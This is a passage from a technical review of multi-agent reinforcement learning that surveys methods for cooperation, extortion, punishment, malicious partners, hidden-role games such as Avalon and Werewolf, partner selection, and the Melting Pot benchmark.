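(reward in the rest of the current game) / B + (average reward in all later games)

where B is the number of parallel games, and it adds up the resulting learning signals over the batch instead of averaging them. An earlier method, M-FOS, omits the division by B, so immediate reward drowns out the effect on the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups trained with M-FOS all ended in defection, while COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other.

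What Meulemans and colleagues' agents learned depended on whom they trained with. Agents trained only against naive learners learned extortion, even if they began as constant defectors. When two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because each rewarded the other for cooperating more. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation, but a group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. No agent there observes another one learning, so none discovers that reciprocating would change its partner's behaviour.

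This also explains a result with LOLA, which can look ahead over several of the partner's updates. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but did badly when they looked many updates ahead, although they had not become constant defectors. Meulemans and colleagues froze one of these many-step policies and trained a new naive learner against it, and the learner was forced into unfair cooperation. The two LOLA agents had been trying to extort each other. Each imagined its partner as a naive learner, and after many imagined updates that partner no longer resembled the real one, which did not give in.

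COALA-PG agents repeated the pattern in CleanUp-Lite. They got naive partners to clean more and zap less, yet those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly. An observer would therefore call the same agent an exploiter or a cooperator depending on whether they had seen it only with naive learners or only with others of its kind.

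### Adapting within a single game

Weis and colleagues removed the separate naive learners in their experiment on agents that infer their partner's policy during play. Their agents adapt during each game and change their networks' weights only between games. Other agents can therefore steer an agent's quick adaptation during a game, and the agent can learn how to steer them through its slower weight updates.

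To test this explanation, Weis and colleagues examined the steps of the process separately. They used a standard training method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), and a new one in which the agent learns to predict whole games and chooses actions by simulating the next 15 rounds.

1. They started with an agent trained only against fixed policies, which had learned, as described earlier, to find the best reply to a new one.
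2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. Mutual cooperation was worth 1 point per round in this version, and the extortioner averaged about 1.25 with A2C and 0.9 with the predictive method, in both cases more than its victim.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then in their lasting policies. With A2C, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

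The second step demonstrates the same problem in a trained network that the r = 0.6 rule demonstrates on paper. The extortioner could exploit the frozen agent because the agent read its partner well and always looked for the best reply. The agent could tell what its partner was doing, but not that refusing might make the partner do something else.

It is harder to tell whether a varied set of partners produces the inference. Agents failed to cooperate when the fixed policies were removed and also when they were told whom they faced, so in this setup variety was necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. But these comparisons measure cooperation, not how well the agents inferred anything about their partners. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed policies for the predictive method, they also changed its initial training data from games between varied policies to random moves, so the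 variety of partners during play was not the only difference.

The kind of variety among partners may also matter. Meulemans and colleagues mixed in partners that learn, while Weis and colleagues mixed in fixed partners. Both mixtures gave agents a reason to move away from constant defection. Neither study tested its agents against partners with malicious aims, and Weis and colleagues used only the prisoner's dilemma. Their agents also defected heavily once they identified a fixed partner that did not reciprocate as tit-for-tat does, so a partner that always cooperates could expect little cooperation from them.

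### Judging the learning algorithm

If a partner's behaviour keeps changing, the agent can instead judge how the partner learns. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a working draft from 2020, Clifton and Riché imagine two designers who each submit a learning algorithm and receive its long-run average reward. The two algorithms form a learning equilibrium, a term from Brafman and Tennenholtz, if neither designer could earn more reward by submitting a different one.

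In Foerster and colleagues' results, two naive learners fail this test because replacing one with a LOLA agent raises that player's average reward from −1.99 to −1.28. Two LOLA agents pass when the only alternatives are the other two rules in the table. But a designer may submit anything, including a fixed extortionate strategy, and Foerster and colleagues expect that someone could find a way to exploit LOLA.

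Clifton and Riché's solution is an algorithm that learns to cooperate and punishes any partner that isn't doing the same. The designers first agree on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of both rewards. In the simpler case, called perfect monitoring, the agent can check each of its partner's actions against what the cooperative algorithm would have done. The agent divides time into blocks, each with a learning part followed by a playing part.

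- If the partner kept to the algorithm throughout the previous block, the agent learns the policy that maximises joint welfare and then plays it.
- If the partner departed from it at any point, the agent learns the policy that holds the partner's best possible reward as low as it can, and plays that for one block.

The learning parts take up a shrinking share of the time, so in the long run almost all the rewards come from the playing parts. Clifton and Riché prove that two agents of this kind form a learning equilibrium, provided that their estimates improve fast enough, that punishment leaves the partner worse off than cooperation, and that no action does permanent damage. The punishment limits the partner's reward even when the partner makes its best reply, so the partner can't soften it by cooperating, as it could with amTFT in Chicken.

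Usually the agent sees only its partner's actions and has to infer the algorithm behind them. In this second case, called imperfect monitoring, Clifton and Riché's agent fits two explanations to the partner's recent play. Under the first, the partner's policy changes from block to block as the cooperative algorithm would change it, while under the second it can change in any way. The agent then compares how probable each explanation makes the observed actions. To allow for chance, it repeats the comparison on 50 random samples of 20 actions drawn from the last 200. It punishes the partner only if the second explanation makes the actions more probable in at least about 95 per cent of the samples, averaged over the last 20 steps.

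This test is fairer to beginners than a test of behaviour would be. A partner that still takes the wrong coins passes if it is learning in the right direction, and one that behaves well for some other reason may fail.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two of these agents learned to cooperate with each other. When one was paired with a naive learner, it detected this and both ended up defecting. The results were similar when the agent also had to estimate its partner's learning rate. In Coins, two of the agents learned to take only coins of their own colour. A naive learner earned less with such an agent than with another naive learner, so the punishment worked, but the agent's own rewards were also very low. The agent had trained its punishment policy only to reduce its partner's reward, and the naive learner never responded by cooperating.

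Clifton and Riché needed a lot of tuning to get these results. The test could count a partner as a defector for taking a different but equally short path to a coin, so they trained the agents to keep their choices somewhat random. The amTFT debit avoids that mistake by comparing values, but it can't be used to identify a partner that is still learning to cooperate. Clifton and Riché's agents also have to know each other's rewards, and a designer who misreports them could shift the agreed policy in their own agent's favour.

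## Partners that want to do harm

Like amTFT, Clifton and Riché's algorithm protects cooperation by threatening to reduce the reward of a partner that misbehaves. This threat works on a partner that wants reward. A malicious partner, whose weight w on the agent's reward is negative, may accept the punishment in order to do damage, or may not mind the punishment at all.

### When punishment costs the partner nothing

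Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. A partner with w = −1 values its own payoff minus the other agent's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0 to it. It gains 4 by defecting once against a cooperator and loses nothing when the other agent punishes it by defecting, so no punishment phase is long enough to deter it.

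Punishment can deter milder malice, but it must last longer. A partner with weight w gains 1 − 3w by defecting once against a cooperator and loses 2 + 2w for each step of mutual defection that replaces mutual cooperation. Without discounting, the punishment outweighs the gain only if it lasts more than (1 − 3w)/(2 + 2w) steps.

| w | Gain from one defection | Loss per step of punishment | Steps needed |
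|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.7 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| −0.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 19 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | no number is enough |

An amTFT agent works out the length of its punishment from the partner's own points, so it would choose one or two steps here. Stopping a partner with w = −0.5 would take three.

At w = −1, the agent has no harsher punishment available. By always defecting, the partner never falls behind the agent, and cooperation would only have given it a tie. In any symmetric game, the partner can likewise secure at least a tie on average, because both players have the same options and payoffs. A threat can work on such a partner only if the game is asymmetric and the agent loses less by doing harm than the partner does. Morri and colleagues' agent has a policy meant to hurt its partner, but in the prisoner's dilemma that policy is to defect, and they tested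 it only on selfish learners. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that CCC has no general guarantee against adversaries, and leave partners that "actively destroy value" to future work.

### Playing for the worst case

If the agent can't change what its partner does, it can still limit the damage. A maximin policy is one that gives the agent the highest reward it can guarantee whatever the partner does:

max over π₁ of [ min over π₂ of V₁(π₁, π₂) ]

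The inner part finds the partner policy that is worst for the agent, and the outer part picks the agent's policy with the highest payoff in that worst case. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with probability p gets an average of p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p against a defector, and more against a cooperator. The worst-case payoff is therefore 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0, so the maximin policy is to defect. The maximin value, also called the security value or safe payoff, is 1.

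The safe policy often has to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, any predictable choice can lose every time, but choosing among the three options at random with equal probability guarantees a tie on average. In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Littman (1994) applied this reasoning to Q-learning for two agents with "diametrically opposed goals". His algorithm, minimax-Q, learns a value for each pair of actions and replaces the usual maximum over the agent's own actions with the maximin value of the next state.

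In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting both punishes a defector and protects the agent from it, so punishment and protection are easy to confuse. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), defecting still punishes a defector, but the safe policy is to cooperate, which guarantees at least 1. An agent that answers defection with defection gets 0. If its partner will defect regardless, the agent therefore loses one point per round by punishing it and gains nothing in return.

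A drawback of maximin play is that it ignores evidence. In the earlier example, where the agent can leave a partner that may Share, Take or Wreck, the worst outcome of staying is −5 points, so a maximin agent leaves for 0 points even if the partner has shared a thousand times.

### Friend or foe

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, allows for both kinds of partner. The agent learns Q₁(s, a₁, a₂), the value to itself of each pair of actions, and then values a state in one of two ways:

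Friend: V₁(s) = max over a₁ and a₂ of Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)
Foe: V₁(s) = max over P₁ of [ min over a₂ of Σ P₁(a₁) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ]

where P₁ is a probability distribution over the agent's actions and the sum runs over those actions. With a friend, the agent assumes that the partner will choose whatever suits the agent best. With a foe, it assumes the opposite, as in minimax-Q.

In the Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), the label determines whether the agent hunts. An agent told that its partner is a friend hunts and expects 4 points, but it gets 0 if the label is wrong. If it is told that its partner is a foe, it doesn't hunt and expects 1 point.

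Friend-or-Foe Q-learning does not work out whether another agent is a friend or a foe. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) argue that it is two algorithms, each for a special class of games. The Friend rule suits games with an outcome that is best for everyone, and the Foe rule suits games with a saddle point, an equilibrium in which neither player is hurt if the other departs from it. The learned Q values must also keep these properties throughout training, which is hard to check in advance.

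Neither the Friend nor the Foe label fits a selfish partner in a social dilemma. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, the Friend rule gives a value of 40, because the agent expects to defect forever against a partner that always cooperates, even at its own expense. The Foe rule gives 10, the value of endless mutual defection. The agent defects under both rules, so it misses the 30 points that two reciprocating players would each get. It could choose a label by estimating the partner's type, as described earlier, but it would still need a third way of valuing a state for partners that cooperate only if it does too.

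### Which mistake costs more

An agent that mistakes a selfish partner for a malicious one misses out on possible cooperation, while the opposite mistake exposes it to harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first mistake loses far more points. An agent that always defects gets about 1 point per round from a partner that would have reciprocated cooperation, which would have earned it 3, so it loses 2. An agent that plays amTFT with one-step punishments against a constant defector averages 0.5 points instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting, so it loses 0.5. If the partner must be one of these two types, the agent should keep offering cooperation unless it is more than 80 per cent sure that the partner is malicious.

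That ratio depends on how much harm the partner can do. When the agent has the option to leave, it loses 3 points a round by leaving a selfish partner that would have kept sharing, and 5 by staying with one that wrecks. It should therefore leave once the chance of malice passes 37.5 per cent. If a Wreck takes away 50 points and a Share still brings 3, it should leave at about 6 per cent.

Misplaced trust is also easier for the agent to discover than misplaced suspicion. An agent that wrongly trusts a partner sees evidence of its mistake in how the partner treats it, usually by losing reward. But an agent that has left, or that always defects, never sees how the partner would have treated a cooperator, so misplaced suspicion can last indefinitely.

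### Three requirements at once

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a standard that guards against both mistakes. Their setting is a known game repeated many times, and the agent has to meet three conditions on its average reward, each to within a small margin ε:

- Targeted optimality: against any partner from a chosen class, it gets what the best response to that partner would get.
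- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it gets at least the value of some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
- Safety: against anyone at all, it gets at least its maximin value.

The agent must reach these levels with high probability after a learning period that doesn't grow too fast as the demands get stricter. The designer picks the target class, on the reasoning that no agent can learn to do well against every conceivable partner. The safety requirement applies to partners outside that class.

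By this standard amTFT is not safe, because a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma keeps amTFT's average payoff below 1 for any fixed length of punishment. Powers and Shoham's own algorithm tests its partner for an opening period and then settles on a policy. After that it tracks its recent average payoff and plays maximin for a while whenever the average drops below the safe level.

The first version required too little cooperation. Its target class was partners that choose their actions with the same probabilities every round, whatever has happened, and the best response to any such partner in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Two copies of an agent that always defects also satisfy compatibility, since mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Powers and Shoham's sequel, *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, widened the class to partners that respond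 to the last few rounds, which includes tit-for-tat. An agent can tell a partner that never forgives a defection from one that always cooperates only by defecting, so the first condition had to be weakened. The agent now has to match only the best result still possible after a period of exploration, given any harm the exploration did.

The new algorithm, Manipulator, offers its partner a deal worth more than the partner's safe payoff and punishes the partner for departing from it. In tournaments of 200,000 rounds over a wide range of games, it did better against copies of itself than any other program did against its own copies. It was noticeably weaker in the most adversarial games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where it had no deal to offer. An agent facing a thoroughly malicious partner also has no deal to offer. None of the programs in these tournaments had the goal of lowering its partner's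 score, so the results give little evidence of how well Manipulator's safeguard would work against one that did.

An agent that always protects itself from malicious partners can be exploited by greedy ones. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, point out that in Chicken a partner that knows the agent will always secure its safe payoff can defect forever, and the agent will give way. Two safe algorithms can therefore never form a learning equilibrium in that game, because either designer would do better to submit an algorithm that keeps defecting. To resist a greedy partner, an agent must be willing to accept less than its safe payoff, which leaves it open to harm from a malicious one.

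Most of these guarantees require knowing the partner's payoffs. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) studies an agent that sees its partner's actions but not the partner's payoffs. The agent has to balance limiting its losses against taking risks to reach a profitable compromise. This setting seems more realistic for malicious partners, since they have reason to hide their aims.

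### Hostility in disguise

An agent can fall back on safety when things have gone wrong, but to do better it has to spot a hostile partner that is pretending to be friendly. Party games with secret roles are the main test of this. In the five-player version of Avalon, three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies, who know each other. In each round the players vote on who goes on a mission, and those chosen secretly vote for it to succeed or fail. Only Spies can vote for failure, and one such vote is enough. Three failed missions win the game for the Spies. Three successful ones win it for the Resistance, unless a Spy called the Assassin then correctly names Merlin, the one Resistance player who knows who the Spies are. Merlin therefore can't be too open about this knowledge.

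*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, an agent for this game. DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to deal out the roles. After every vote and mission, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and gives zero probability to any deal that logic rules out. For instance, when a two-person mission fails, at least one of the pair must be a Spy, so a Resistance player on that mission knows the other is a Spy. To choose its moves, DeepRole simulates the next part of the game many times, shifting towards actions that would have done better. It uses neural networks to estimate each side's chances of winning after that part.

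DeepRole learned only by playing itself. Serrino and colleagues then put it into games with people on a public website, where it neither read nor wrote chat messages. The table gives the percentage of games that the fifth player's side won.

| Fifth player | Other four | All games | As Resistance | As Spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 46.9 | 34.4 | 65.6 |
| Human | DeepRole | 38.8 | 25.6 | 57.8 |
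| DeepRole | Humans | 60.0 | 51.4 | 67.4 |
| Human | Humans | 48.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 |

The comparison among four DeepRole agents is reliable because it draws on thousands of games, but the third row draws on only 80. DeepRole also happened to be a Spy in 43 of those 80 games, when 32 would be usual, and Spies win more often. With the normal mix of roles, its 60 per cent win rate would be nearer 58 per cent. Its advantage over a human in either role alone is small enough to be due to chance.

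In five-player games, the two hidden Spies won about 60 per cent of games between people and 66 per cent of games between DeepRole agents. The probability DeepRole assigned to the true pair of Spies rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded, but in games where three failed, it often had not worked out who they were. A Spy can't wait forever to sabotage a mission, because each success brings the Resistance closer to winning, but a hostile partner outside such games may face no deadline.

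More recent work uses language models, which can talk. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first rewarded a model only for winning. Its win rate in Avalon rose unsteadily from about 23 to 39 per cent. In Werewolf, where hidden wolves try to outlast the villagers, it peaked at about 88 per cent and fell back to 38. When they rewarded a model for naming each player's side from a record of an Avalon game, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. Four other models improved at the same kind of task in Avalon, Werewolf or both. The gains were largest late in a game, when there was more evidence. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) also describes the final result of a Werewolf game as a very noisy measure of how well an agent played. An agent that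 has to recognise hostility probably needs training on that task directly, which requires games whose hidden roles are later revealed.

Agents also get better at concealment with training. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a model learned Werewolf by playing every role against itself, rewarded mainly for winning. The wolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. Wolves that survived to the end had posed as a plausible villager in about 59 per cent of their interactions, compared with 35 per cent for wolves voted out earlier. A detector trained only on clumsy wolves may do badly against more skilled ones.

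### Hostile members of a group

Powers and colleagues extend their criteria to groups in which some members may be hostile. They divide the players into those that use the algorithm (X), those in the target class, and everyone else (Z), and assume that the players in Z may conspire. Once the agents have learned how the target players behave, the players in X look for the joint policy that solves

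max over π_X of [ min over π_Z of Σ V_i(π_X, π_Z) ]

where the sum runs over the players in X, and each of them must still get at least its own safe payoff whatever Z does. Suppose two cooperators can harvest separately for 5 points each, or together for 3 each, and a hostile third player can wipe out one separate harvest but can't touch a joint one. The worst-case totals are 5 and 6, so the pair should stay together.

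The players in X find each other by all repeating one fixed move for a set number of rounds and then switching to another. They then try to agree on a joint plan. If the plan doesn't produce the expected rewards, they identify at least one player who is not cooperating, exclude that player and start again. An agent left on its own plays maximin. Powers and colleagues prove that this works with high probability after a learning period of manageable length, when the target class consists of players whose habits don't change. However, a hostile player can copy the opening signal, and the others will detect it only after it disrupts the plan. The guarantee applies to long-run averages in a repeated game, so it doesn't protect against a member that cooperates until a single betrayal can do lasting damage.

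The requirement that each player keep its own safe payoff matters because the players have separate rewards. A team with one shared reward would meet it automatically, since whatever is best for the team is best for every loyal member. Members of such a team can be loyal, incompetent or hostile, but not selfish in the sense used here, and once the loyal members have recognised each other they have nothing to bargain over. The Resistance players in Avalon, for example, need to find out who is on their side, but they never need to work out how to deal with a selfish player who would cooperate if that raised its own reward.

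## Groups and unfamiliar partners

In a two-player game, an agent that loses reward because of another player's choice knows who caused the loss, and defecting in reply hurts only that partner. In a larger group, the agent may not know who caused the loss, and defecting may hurt everyone.

### One defector among five

Suppose five agents can each put 1 point into a pot. The pot triples and the agents share it equally, so each point returns 0.6 points to every agent, including its contributor.

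| Number contributing | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | – |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If one agent withholds its point, it gains 0.4 and each of the other four loses 0.6. If one of those four then withholds in reply, the original defector loses 0.6, but so does each of the three agents that kept contributing. The retaliator's own payoff rises from 1.4 to 1.8, so its retaliation looks to the others like more free-riding.

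If the agents see only the size of the pot, a contributor can tell that someone withheld but not which of the other four it was. It could play tit-for-tat towards the whole group, contributing only if everyone else did so in the last round. When all five follow that rule, a single slip ends cooperation for good. The other four withhold in the next round, and from the round after that nobody contributes. A more tolerant agent might contribute as long as at least three of the other four did. Cooperation then survives a single slip, but a permanent free-rider can collect 2.4 points a round, which is more than the 2 it would get by contributing.

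Help can be as hard to trace as harm. Malenfant and Richards give the example of someone who leaves the parking space in front of a neighbour's house free while the neighbour is out. The neighbour benefits but may never know that anyone did them a favour, so they can't return it.

### Learning to match how much others help

One way to respond to a group is to help about as much as others do. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, train two kinds of agent together. An innovator cares only about its own reward. An imitator gets its own reward plus a scaled version of

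−(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

so it loses reward for being either less helpful or more helpful than the innovator. Niceness is a running total of how much an agent's actions have helped or harmed others, with older actions counting for less.

In the simpler version of the method, the researchers decide what to count. In Coins, each coin taken from the other player counts as −1. If the innovator has just taken two of the imitator's coins and the imitator has taken none, the formula gives −4. The imitator can raise this to −1 by taking one coin back. In Cleanup, the researchers count how often an agent removes waste from the river.

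In the more general version, the imitator learns what to count. A network estimates how each of the innovator's actions changes the imitator's own expected reward:

niceness of an action = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s and a are the innovator's state and action, and Q and V predict the imitator's reward. In 100 test episodes of Coins, the network scored taking the imitator's coins at −0.35 on average and everything else at almost exactly 0, although no one had specified which actions were harmful. Unlike an amTFT agent, the imitator doesn't need to know the innovator's rewards, but it has to see the innovator's states and actions. It also judges its own behaviour with the same network, which makes sense only if both agents have the same options and payoffs.

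Eccles and colleagues tested groups of one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, these groups cleaned and earned far more than five selfish agents. In a typical episode, the innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, where overpicking destroys the supply, selfish agents picked their apples on average only a tenth of the way through the episode. Picking at an even rate would put that average at the halfway point. Groups with imitators also overpicked early in training, but later recovered and earned more.

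The innovator cleans because if it stops, the imitators stop too, and then no one gets apples. When the researchers formed a group entirely from copies of a trained innovator and let them continue learning, cleaning soon collapsed. Imitators trained only to copy the innovator's typical actions, without the niceness term, did no better than selfish agents because they didn't respond to what the innovator was doing in the current episode.

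This threat works without the imitators having to identify the selfish agent, because each group has only one, the innovator, and they know in advance which agent to watch. If a group had two innovators, one that cleaned and one that didn't, an imitator that cleaned less to match the second would also punish the first.

In Coins, the imitators got less cooperation from their partner than amTFT does. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT switches between two sharply different policies, which gives a learner a clearer signal. However, amTFT is hard to extend to a game like Cleanup, where the group earns most if some agents clean while others eat apples. Agents can divide the work in many ways, so there is no single cooperative policy to compare with the behavior of an agent that is eating apples. Zhou and colleagues later showed that Reciprocators, which also learn to return help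 and harm, resist exploitation by agents trained to steer other learners.

### Punishing together

If a group can identify the defector, its members can coordinate their response. In *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) aim for an algorithm that no agent can gain from abandoning on its own, a property that Clifton and Riché call a learning equilibrium. Each agent in a group of N learns 2N + 1 Q functions. One estimates the group's total reward. The rest are two for each member, which estimate how much that member could get by defecting while the others cooperate and how much it could still get if the others combined against it.

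From these values, the agents work out how many rounds of punishment would cancel the gain from one defection:

K = (value of defecting − value of cooperating) / (value of cooperating − value under punishment), rounded up

One round is again enough in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, but Jacq and colleagues added an extra round in their experiments because it made the agents noticeably harder for selfish learners to exploit.

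One test with three players is a game about sharing a cake. If everyone shares, each player gets a third. If one player robs the others, it gets half and they get nothing. A player can also poison the cake, which earns that player nothing and lowers what the others can get. When two players poison the cake, the third can't get more than 0. Compared with sharing, a robber therefore gains 1/6 of a cake from the theft and loses 1/3 in a round of punishment. Each of the two innocent punishers also loses 1/3 in that round, even when the punishment is correctly aimed.

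A selfish Q-learner placed with two of these agents learned to share and scored the same as a third such agent would have. In two-player games, selfish learners never did better against the algorithm than the algorithm did against itself. Morri and colleagues point out that the algorithm mostly prevents exploitation but brings about cooperation only when several agents in the game use it.

The method needs a lot of information and trust. Every agent must see everyone's actions and rewards. The agents tell each other when they are experimenting, so that the others don't mistake an experiment for a defection, and they agree on whom to punish. The game has to treat all players alike and restart repeatedly, so that the agents can take turns benefiting if the best joint plan favours one of them. Unfamiliar agents with separate designers would be unlikely to meet these conditions, and a hostile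 agent could excuse its defections as experiments unless the others could check its claims.

The guarantee also covers only one defector at a time. If several agents defect together, Jacq and colleagues suggest treating them as a single opponent and punishing them for longer, but they leave this to future work.

### Choosing partners by their record

An agent can avoid a defector instead of punishing it. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), each agent in a population sees what every other agent did in its last game and picks one of them for a round of the prisoner's dilemma. The chosen agent can't refuse. Since each game has only two players, an agent knows who defected against it and can retaliate without hurting anyone else.

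All the agents were selfish Q-learners. When paired at random, they learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose their partners, they also began by defecting, because they hadn't yet learned to choose well and a good record brought no benefit. By about episode 2,500 they had learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, so that they could exploit them. Agents that were often chosen then learned to defect against partners with a bad record, and from around episode 5,000 exploitation fell steeply. Mutual cooperation became the most common result at about episode 10,000, by which time 90 per cent of the agents chosen had cooperated in their last game. After 15,000 episodes most agents were playing tit-for-tat.

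The record showed only an agent's last action, not the reason for it. An agent that had just defected against an exploiter therefore looked like a defector, and others chose it less often. Agents that always cooperated had only cooperation on their records and were protected by others' retaliation, so at one stage they earned the most reward. Retaliating was itself a contribution to a shared good, since all the cooperators benefited while the retaliator bore the loss.

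Agents in real settings can rarely see everyone else's last move. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with agents that remembered only how others had last treated them. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent when only the agent that chose its partner learned from each meeting whether the other was a good partner. It rose above 40 per cent when the chosen agent learned this too, but exploitation remained common.

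The agents did much better when they could also observe a few games they didn't play in. Leung and colleagues let one randomly chosen third agent watch each game and remember both players' moves. In a population of 30, over 90 per cent of games then ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents the figure fell to about 85 per cent, but adding a second observer per game brought it back above 90 per cent. Each agent saw only about one extra game per round, so it still didn't see most games.

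When agents had only their own experience to guide them, they picked an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, mostly returning to those they already knew. This left them exposed when a familiar partner changed its policy. When they also had information from observers, they picked an average of 4.26 different partners and chose tit-for-tat agents much more often. Tit-for-tat agents, which the population needs to make defection unprofitable, can survive only with cooperative partners.

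### When information about others helps

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, August 2026) examines what happens when agents can meet only their neighbours in a network, and what happens when they learn more about the partners they choose. Each population had 32 agents. An agent that cooperated lost one unit and its partner gained five, so conditions were fairly favourable to cooperation.

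When Son and colleagues matched neighbours at random, denser networks led to more defection. Most populations ended in complete mutual defection when any two agents had more than a 20 per cent chance of being linked, which gave each agent more than about six neighbours. The researchers explain that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same policy several times in a row, so returning cooperation brings less future benefit, much as if the agent had a lower discount factor.

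Mutual defection was also more common when agents were fewer links apart. In one type of network, the researchers kept the average number of neighbours at four but rewired some links to create shortcuts across the population. When the average distance between two agents was more than 3.5 links, less than 60 per cent of games ended in mutual defection. When it was below 3, the figure exceeded 90 per cent in some networks. Son and colleagues attribute this to defection spreading from neighbour to neighbour and reaching the whole population sooner when paths are short.

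In further experiments, agents could choose any other agent as a partner, and the researchers varied what they knew about each other. Mutual cooperation became common when agents saw only a partner's last action, but fell below 30 per cent when they also knew the partner's identity. A defector mostly played the one victim it had picked, so it only had to learn how to treat that agent. A cooperator attracted many partners and had to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploited it. When identities were hidden, a cooperator could learn a single rule for all partners that had last defected.

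Longer records reduced this problem. When agents saw a partner's last five or ten actions as well as its identity, more than half of games ended in mutual cooperation, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without identities. But without identities, longer records made cooperation slower to develop, because defectors used them to find easy victims. A single cooperative move could come from an agent that always cooperates or from one that retaliates, but ten in a row more likely come from one that always cooperates. Cooperation recovered only once most of the victims had learned to retaliate.

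These results fit with those of Leung and colleagues, whose agents needed some information about how others behaved towards third parties. Information about past conduct helped when it let cooperators find each other and left agents with bad records worse off, but it did harm when it mainly helped exploiters choose targets. All these populations consisted of selfish learners playing the prisoner's dilemma, so the results don't show whether partner choice would hinder a malicious agent. Such an agent could at least have found victims easily, because chosen agents couldn't refuse to play.

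### Partners without a record

An agent can't choose partners by their record if they are anonymous, and estimating each partner's type separately takes a lot of computation if there are many of them. In *Learning to cooperate against ensembles of diverse opponents*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2023) instead have the agent work out which response to its policy would earn a partner the most reward, and then the most reward the agent itself could earn against that response. The agent trains on a mixture of this amount and its actual reward.

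With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a partner's best reply to an agent that always cooperates is always to defect. The agent could then earn at most 1 point per round, by defecting too. If the agent plays tit-for-tat instead, a patient partner's best reply is always to cooperate, and the agent could earn 4 points per round by defecting against a partner that does so. The calculation therefore moves an overly trusting agent towards tit-for-tat even if no partner has exploited it yet. It uses no model of any particular partner, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the population.

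Perera and colleagues report that such agents establish and maintain cooperation in mixed populations. Their analysis also implies that an agent that meets many constant defectors can raise its actual reward by playing a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. The risk is that two agents with this policy would never cooperate, because each would wait for the other to do so first.

### Melting Pot

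Most of the experiments so far tested agents with partners they had trained with, or with simple learners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of test environments for multi-agent learning designed to measure how agents cope with strangers. Each test scenario combines a "substrate", which is a game's map, rules and rewards, with a "background population" of ready-made agents. Researchers train their own "focal" agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but these agents never meet the background population before the test. The focal agents' score is their average reward.

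*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls a scenario "resident mode" if focal agents outnumber the strangers. In other scenarios, a few focal agents visit a group of strangers. In the game with the pot of points, the right behaviour can vary greatly from one scenario to the next. The last two columns give each focal agent's reward per round.

| Group | Focal agents contribute | Focal agents withhold |
|---|---|---|
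| One focal agent, four strangers who always contribute | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| One focal agent, four strangers who never contribute | −0.4 | 0 |
| One focal agent, four strangers who contribute only if everyone else did last time | 2.0 | 2.4 once, then 0 |
| Four focal agents, one stranger who never contributes | 1.4 | 0 |

A visitor can easily recognise strangers who never contribute. To tell unconditional contributors from unforgiving ones, however, it has to withhold its own contribution, which carries the same risk as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the last row, the best response to an obvious free-rider is to tolerate it. The score counts only the focal agents' rewards, so in the first row exploiting the strangers raises it. A high score is therefore evidence of skill with strangers, but not necessarily of cooperativeness.

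Focal agents trained without the background population have only met each other, so they will handle exploiters well only if some of them behaved like exploiters during training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* adds that a group in which each agent learns one fixed role will tend to do badly, because the test may pick several agents with the same role and none with another. Agents do better if they can fill whatever role the others leave open.

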